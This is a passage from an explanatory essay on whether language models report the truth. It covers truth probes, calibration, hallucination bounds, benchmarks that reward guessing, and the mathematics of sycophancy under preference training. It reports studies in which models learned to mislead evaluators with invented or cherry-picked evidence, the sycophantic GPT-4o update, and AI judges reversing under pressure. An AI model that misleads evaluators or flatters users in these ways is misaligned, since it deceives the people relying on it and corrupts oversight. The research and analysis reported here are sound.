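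The same probes did badly on a change that looks much easier. When researchers trained them only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, as would a rule such as "true if the first number is larger", which is always right on the training statements and always wrong on the test statements. The smaller model's probe seems to have learned a similar rule. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that probes trained on a single task can fail to generalize, depending on the layer, the instructions and the difficulty of the task.

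Like the human simulator, some rules that compete with truth concern what people believe. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods that use no labels or labels from an easier task. The methods had to pick which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in a solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually changed it by less than two.

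The problem was worse for political statements. When the researchers asked for factual correctness, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as to math.

In the one encouraging result, a probe trained only on number comparisons could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones in a model with 70 billion parameters, scoring 0.87 on the same kind of measure that Mallen and colleagues used. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the score was 0.67. Canavan and colleagues could discover all this only because they had the correct answers. They warn that a method could fail unnoticed on questions that people can't check.

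Which rule a model follows can depend on when its training stops. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave language models examples of claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The examples fit two rules equally well: judging whether a claim is true, and judging whether it sounds true. The models then judged common misconceptions and surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, for which the two rules give different answers. From one saved version to the next during training, the models repeatedly switched between the rules, although their results on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

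In a similar test, the models could either do arithmetic or continue a pattern in the earlier answers. One model's accuracy fell from 81% to zero and returned to 82% over 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 2% of the text it had processed by then. These models had not been trained to report what they know, but the results make it harder to assume that training will reliably favor truth when two rules fit the examples equally well.

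### Telling the model how good the evaluator is

Several entrants in the prize competition suggested training a reporter on answers from increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might learn to simulate an evaluator only somewhat better than the best one in its training data. Developers could prevent this by labeling each answer with the quality of its evaluator. But the reporter might then learn what each label meant in the training data and behave unpredictably when given a label that no real evaluator had received.

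In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this by training a model on articles with a progressive or conservative slant and describing the slant in each prompt. They then asked the model to write for an unbiased evaluator, a description that had never appeared in training. Another AI model rated 64.8% of its pairs of articles on opposing positions as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the method recovered a little under half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles.

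In a second experiment, a model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, from 33% to 100%. If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on the suggestibility. Both responses earned 1 point on average, so without information about the suggestibility, a model couldn't raise its average score by checking the sum.

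The researchers then set the suggestibility to 0%, a value the model had never seen. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information, and accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. The method worked in six of nine training runs. In the other three, the model went on agreeing with wrong answers.

This supports Harris and colleagues' view that a model can make sensible use of a description it has never seen, though they are unsure how far that ability extends. The experiment is a weak test of whether a model will report what its evaluators can't see. At any suggestibility below 67%, the model got more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it, so it was rewarded for accuracy on about half of the training prompts. The researchers could set those rewards because they knew the correct sums. In the vault, developers who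 can't detect the tampering don't know which answers to reward, whatever description of the evaluator they put in the prompt.

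## Language models trained to predict text

The human simulator gives the answer that an evaluator would believe. Similarly, a language model trained only to predict text, called a base model, continues a text the way its author probably would. Most chatbots start out as base models. A base model's training text comes from people who wanted to inform, sell, argue or entertain, and nobody has marked which parts are true.

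At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the writer used. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, called the cross-entropy.

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, the same one that Hubinger chose for the predictor, but here it scores forecasts of what people write. Suppose that 60% of sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra, 30% with Sydney and 10% with Melbourne. A model that matches these shares has an average loss of 0.90. A model that gives Canberra 98% and the other two cities 1% each has a loss of 1.85, so training would lower the probability it gives Canberra, even though Canberra is correct.

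Truth affects a language model's training loss because it affects what people write. Someone who looks up Australia's capital in an atlas writes Canberra. A model that can add predicts the last line of a calculation better than one that has only memorized common sums. When writers make mistakes, the model's accuracy depends on whether they make the same ones. The table uses invented figures to show how often people write each answer to two questions.

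| | Year a certain bridge opened | How long goldfish remember things |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 40% | 40% |
| Most common false answer | 6% | 55% |
| All other false answers | 54% | 5% |
| Accuracy if the model answers in proportion to these shares | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy if the model always gives the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |

The writers are right equally often about both questions. Those who are wrong about the bridge give many different years, so the correct year is still the most common answer. But most mistakes about goldfish repeat the same myth, that they forget everything within seconds. A larger model trained on more text would learn more exactly how often each answer appears, but this wouldn't make its answer about goldfish more accurate.

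### Confidence in whole answers

A model can phrase the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so calibrated probabilities for single words don't obviously give it calibrated confidence in its answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by having a model answer each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that its most common answer is right for about 70% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence in that answer.

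Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, but poor calibration increases their loss. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model gives its top answer a total probability of 70% across all phrasings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the model's average loss on these questions by 0.023. Training reduces the loss, so a well-trained model should have few easy improvements like this left. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence, would reduce its loss.

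Making every phrasing of the answer "Paris" less likely is difficult because the model writes one word at a time. It has to adjust the probability of the first word, which might be "It's" or "The", so it needs an estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected calibration only where a model can easily predict its own answers. They have only partial proofs for this part of the argument, so it depends more on experiments.

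They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Two things weakened the calibration:

- *Reasoning before answering.* Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident in math. On grade-school problems their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of their answers. The same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. Reasoning helps because the model can't tell in advance where it will lead, and for the same reason the model has no early estimate of its answer.
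- *Training on preferences or rewards.* Many models that had gone through this kind of training were overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version trained further on example answers, with the same loss, were better calibrated than a version that was then trained on preferences between answers.

OpenAI found the same change in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Rewards and preferences usually aren't proper scoring rules, so a model can increase its reward by becoming more certain than its accuracy justifies.

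Strictly, the loss calibrates a model to what people write. A model that had learned the shares in the table perfectly would always be right about the bridge with 40% confidence and always be wrong about goldfish with 55% confidence. The tested models probably did better because each prompt began with five answered examples, which made the text look like a quiz with an answer key, and answer keys contain few mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the same result for questions about common misconceptions.

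Good calibration can also hide errors that many people share. A model that answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer is well calibrated if it gets 80 right, even if the 20 it gets wrong include all 10 questions about common misconceptions.

### Better chess than the players in the data

A model that imitates people can do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict moves in chess games from the free website Lichess. The models received only the written moves and the result of each game, not the rules or a picture of the board. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. In games against a chess engine, the first two reached a rating of around 1500, but the third did not outperform the players it learned from.

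The models played this well only at low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely options. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to 90%. At temperatures near zero, the model always plays the most likely move.

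At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned the data perfectly plays like a randomly chosen player in each position, so its average result can't be better than the best player's. At low temperature, it plays the move that would win a vote among the players. Suppose each of five players always finds the best move in a different fifth of all positions and chooses randomly among ten legal moves in the rest. Each player then finds the best move 28% of the time. In every position, the model assigns the best move a probability of 28% and each of the other nine moves 8%. At low temperature it therefore always plays the best move, even though four of the five players are guessing in each position.

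As in Condorcet's theorem, this works only if the players tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position one player knows the best move, two fall for the same trap, and two guess. The mistaken move gets 44% of the probability and the best move 24%, so a low temperature makes the mistake certain.

Zhang and colleagues used the engine to examine the moves of the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this pattern if the vote mostly prevents occasional blunders.

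Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The moves in the third model's data were indeed less varied in positions that occurred often. But this comparison covers only three datasets and mostly leaves out the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. They also stress that the effect removes errors, and that they have no evidence of a model finding ideas that a human expert couldn't.

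Low temperature makes it harder to measure a model's confidence. If the model gives the same answer 50 times, the variation that Nakkiran and colleagues used for this measurement disappears.

### Imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, uses questions like the one about goldfish to measure imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that models learn from human text. The large models of the time were much less truthful than people, and Lin and colleagues thought making models larger was unlikely to fix this.

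That still seems a reasonable view of pure text prediction, since the models Wen and colleagues tested at this stage kept switching between what is true and what sounds true. But most people use models that have had further training, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers.

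Some wrong answers remain. The largest Llama model in Gho and colleagues' experiment must have got at least 17% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong at first, because reconsidering raised its accuracy by that much. A high score today would also mean less than in 2021, because the questions have been public for years and models may have learned the answers from their training text.

### Why rare facts lead to errors

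Models also make mistakes about facts that hardly anyone writes about. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that text prediction leads to such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes:

1. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.
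2. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the text didn't give that person's birthday. So about 20% of new statements from the same source should also be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.
3. Writers who mention a birthday normally give a date. A model that matches their habits will also give a date for these people, instead of saying that it doesn't know.
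4. The model can only guess, and 364 out of 365 dates are wrong. It will therefore be wrong in about 20% of cases.

The exact result for birthdays is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration. With *s* = 20%, a billion statements and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With a million statements the guarantee falls to 7.7%, because the third term is much larger.

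*δ* is the difference between how often the model and the writers produce any of the responses to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. If the two frequencies differ, scaling these probabilities up or down could reduce the model's loss, so training should bring *δ* close to zero. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would avoid errors, but its *δ* would be large because writers give that answer far less often.

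Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound for other kinds of errors. Suppose someone uses a model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, when half of them are valid. If the model is calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right, it makes errors when writing at least about twice as often as when sorting. If it sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, it will write errors at least about 20% of the time.

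Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a simpler version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) objects that their framework does not define truth separately from the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, and a false statement that appears there does not. The 2025 paper instead assumes that the training text is entirely true, and argues that mistakes in real text would probably lead to even more errors.

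The definition hardly matters for birthdays, because a guessed date is almost always false, but it matters more for facts that follow a pattern. A model that has never seen the statement that 48,316 is even can still get it right. The 20% figure applies only to facts that nobody could infer, and we don't know what share of people's questions are about such facts.

The 2023 title also makes calibration sound worse than it is. In the theorem, a calibrated model makes claims about as often as writers do, and its confidence can still be informative. If a semantically calibrated model gives 50 different birthdays in 50 attempts, its confidence in each is 2%, and a developer could have the system withhold answers with such low confidence. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and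 say "I don't know" to everything else.

### Tests that reward guessing

Finished chatbots still guess, even if developers can train models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer containing invented facts.

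In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, two models can each reliably answer 600. On the other 400, one model answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 40 right. If only correct answers count, the guessing model wins by 640 to 600. If each wrong answer also costs a point, its 360 mistakes reduce its score to 280.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Someone who is right with probability *p* then expects to earn

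*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and the guesser's score would be −2,600. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because developers can ignore a separate test for hallucinations if guessing still improves their results on the famous ones.

This shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess, but not how much of the guessing that incentive causes. Users may also prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, and training on users' approval would then encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalized it. A guess can also be useful when someone can easily check it, as with a fix for a computer program. No single threshold suits every use, so the proposal is to include a threshold in each question.

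### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. A model that gets 65% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 21% of all questions. The table shows results from the fall of 2026. The September figures aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from an earlier version of the test, before the company removed questions that had become too easy.

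| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | OpenAI | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. So a model can answer many factual questions correctly and still guess on most of the ones it can't answer.

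The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The previous Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and had a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it got only about 59% right but less than 5% wrong.

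Google's models used to guess much more. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. The change in questions is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 11%. These models all learned to predict text, so the large differences between them suggest that much depends on what developers do afterward. A model can guess less without getting fewer answers right. GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its accuracy was four points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

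A model can also get a low rate by answering almost nothing. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The company's overall ranking now counts both accuracy and the avoidance of guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the avoidance of guessing a weight of 5%. Under these weights, the model that answered "I don't know" to 400 questions would score 11 points, and the one that guessed would score 6.4. A model that answered no questions would still score 5.

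## Language models trained on user approval

Developers usually turn a text predictor into a chatbot by training it first on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's judgments of its own answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). RLHF often makes a well-calibrated model overconfident. It also trains the model to win approval, which people may give because an answer is right or because it agrees with them.

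### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training typically works as follows:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The raters may be hired workers or ordinary users.
2. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. If they prefer answer A in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's reward is ln 3 = 1.10 higher.
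3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers also penalize the model for drifting away from its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Training therefore tries to maximize

average reward − (1/*β*) × distance from the starting model,

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger *β* makes drifting cheaper, so *β* measures optimization pressure. Nothing in this objective mentions truth. It can enter only through what the raters know, and a human simulator that always gave the answer its raters believed would score very well.

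### When approval makes answers more accurate

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how much this training changes any behavior. They start from a known result, that the best possible model under the objective gives answer *y* the probability

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) *e*^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*.

Here *π*₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward, and *Z* is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows with its reward.

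Let *g* measure the behavior, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let E₀ be an average over the starting model's answers. After training, the average of *g* is E₀[*g e*^(*βr*)]/*Z*. Subtracting the original average, E₀[*g*], and using *Z* = E₀[*e*^(*βr*)] gives

change in *g* = (E₀[*g e*^(*βr*)] − E₀[*g*] E₀[*e*^(*βr*)]) / *Z* = Cov₀(*g*, *e*^(*βr*)) / *Z*.

*Z* is always positive, so the change in accuracy has the same sign as the covariance. Accuracy rises if the starting model's correct answers tend to have higher weights than its wrong answers, and falls if they tend to have lower weights.

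One test question is whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise. Suppose the starting model correctly says no 60% of the time, and raters prefer that answer in 75% of comparisons. With *β* = 1, the right answer has weight 3 and the wrong one has weight 1. *Z* is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and the covariance is 0.6 × 3 − 0.6 × 2.2 = 0.48. Accuracy rises by 0.48/2.2, or 22 percentage points, to 82%.

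Now suppose the user adds "I think the answer is yes", and raters prefer the answer that agrees in 75% of comparisons. If the model still starts at 60% accuracy, *Z* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 and the covariance is 0.6 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.8 = −0.48. Accuracy falls by 27 points, to 33%.

The table shows the share of correct answers as pressure increases. Each unit of *β* triples the odds of the answer raters favor, much as each round of selection by the approving judge doubled the ratio of right to wrong answers.

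| *β* | Raters favor the right answer, model starts at 60% | Raters favor the wrong answer, model starts at 60% | Raters favor the wrong answer, model starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| 1 | 82% | 33% | 97% |
| 2 | 93% | 14% | 92% |
| 4 | 99% | 2% | 55% |

A model that is already certain barely moves at first, because it writes few wrong answers for training to amplify. For a behavior that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

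change = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *p* is the behavior's initial frequency, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.0099 for one that is right 99% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is practically immune if it stays confident whatever the user believes. The last column shows that this protection has limits. If raters clearly favor the wrong answer, enough pressure overcomes even 99% confidence.

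### Rare answers with very high ratings

Light training can improve accuracy while heavier training with the same reward model ruins it. Suppose every true answer gets a reward of 1, 99% of false answers get 0, and the other 1% are so persuasive that they get 4. True answers then have a much higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.04.

If the model starts at 60% accuracy, *β* = 1 raises this to 73%. At *β* = 2, each persuasive false answer has a weight of *e*⁸, or about 2,981, compared with 7.4 for a true answer. Persuasive false answers rise from 0.4% of the model's answers to 71%, and accuracy falls to 26%. At *β* = 3, accuracy is 2%.

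The weights are exponential, so a few extreme rewards eventually count for more than the average. The resulting shift can also go from agreement to correction. In Shapira and colleagues' example, a few corrections are rated very highly, and light training suppresses them in favor of agreement while heavy training makes them dominant. In either direction, a trial run with little optimization could give the wrong idea of what more optimization would do.

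### Which bias in the raters matters

When training is light, average rewards are enough to predict whether a model will become more or less likely to agree with a user's false belief. For a prompt that states such a belief, each answer that agrees can be paired with each answer that corrects it, and each pair has log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log odds is positive. If the choices don't fit, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

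Training can make a model agree with users less even when raters choose agreement more often than not. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so light training would make the model agree less.

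Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. They used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how much each answer agreed with them. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the role of users, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices in five countries.

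Much of this preference was for agreeing with people who were right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets. For invalid moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The conjecture would predict the high figure in Chatbot Arena, where people rated answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways. The gaps are also based on wins and losses rather than log odds, so they don't by themselves determine what a reward model would learn.

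### Tests on reward models, and a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement over correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human choices.

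On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user. The share was similar for all three models, although the largest had nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. When another model wrote several answers and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of answers made agreement more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others. A version of this model with full preference training was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

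The measured preference may partly be for style, because the two sets of answers came from a model given different instructions, and the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or assured. Even so, the reward models scored the correcting answers higher on most prompts, so a user's false belief doesn't automatically lead to a higher score for an answer that agrees with it.

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty *λ* from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

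*λ* = (1/*β*) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if this is negative, where *m*₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and *m*₀ that of correcting ones. In the muscle example, *λ* is ln 3, which cancels the raters' preference exactly and leaves accuracy at 60%. They prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest to the result of ordinary preference training. The model can therefore still learn whatever else raters value, such as clarity.

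The proposal to penalize models for agreeing with users who are wrong includes no training experiment, but it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Developers would need a program that reliably detects agreement, including implied agreement, and a model might learn to give answers that fool it. Developers would also need to know when users are wrong, so the penalty offers little help on questions whose answers nobody can check.

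### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. In its failed GPT-4o update of April 2025, it added a signal based on users' clicks. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in its early assessment, this addition and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

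A small change in the weight of user feedback can switch training from favoring correction to favoring agreement. Suppose the main signal scores correcting a user one point above agreeing, while user feedback scores agreeing two points above correcting. If feedback has a weight of 20% and the main signal 80%, correcting scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher overall. If feedback has a weight of 40%, agreeing scores 0.2 points higher.

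The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company's release process included no test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response. That response was a poor check because it measured the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and said it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about behavior to block a release, even when user tests look good.

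### When raters can and can't check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* covers both the programming experiment in which evaluators' error rate rose after preference training and an experiment with questions about long stories. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and they could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The training raised approval in all three of the study's setups but barely improved correctness.

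| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. The programs they wrote were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

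In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the story task. During training, the language model received only about the first tenth of a typical story. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. When they repeated the training, the language model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

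They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Preference training raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 72%, even though the reward still came only from a model of what users prefer. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounted for most of the gain.

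The covariance formula predicts this. If the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, correctness has almost no covariance with reward, and training can only make arguments sound better. When the reward model can check an answer against the story, the same kind of approval favors correct answers.

The original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. So the evaluators' higher error rates still show that such models can mislead people, but probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary preference training. Chandna and colleagues accept that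 optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Raters who defend choices they didn't make

A rater's explanation of a choice is weak evidence that they thought it through. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, when participants were asked to explain, they were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had selected it. They missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every one. One participant had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the morning star. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

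Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that their choices were wrong. Real training data also records the choice, not the explanation. A more direct sign that ratings are unreliable is that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Wu also reversed some of the choices in a training set at random. Reversing 16% of them halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took 33%. Developers might not notice such errors, because reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy at predicting human choices by less than one percentage point. With half of the choices reversed, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random, yet the scores of the answers it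 picked kept rising as it chose from more of them.

Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

AI judges can also give in to pressure from users. Wu tested fifteen judges, and nine nearly always objected when calmly told that they had chosen the answer they had not chosen. But when a user openly pressed them to change their minds, the typical judge gave in about 91% of the time. A judge's instructions can also affect the model trained with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasize values such as empathy and social harmony, and it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than with judges told to play those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect.

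### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training may get more of the blame for sycophancy than it deserves. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. In one test, a user challenged the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. The table shows how often the models gave up those answers.

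| Model | Text prediction only | After example responses | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to abandon a right answer. Yang and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed with users' opinions and how far they protected users' feelings. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example responses. The largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

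This is compatible with the covariance formula, which allows approval to push in either direction. But it weakens the common claim that sycophancy comes mainly from human raters. It also means that an agreement penalty would leave much of the sycophancy in place, since it only prevents an increase over the starting model.

Human preferences might still be partly responsible, though indirectly. Developers had used larger chatbots to write many of the example responses, and those chatbots had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three models' preference data, the preferred answers activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones.

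### How sycophantic models are in 2026

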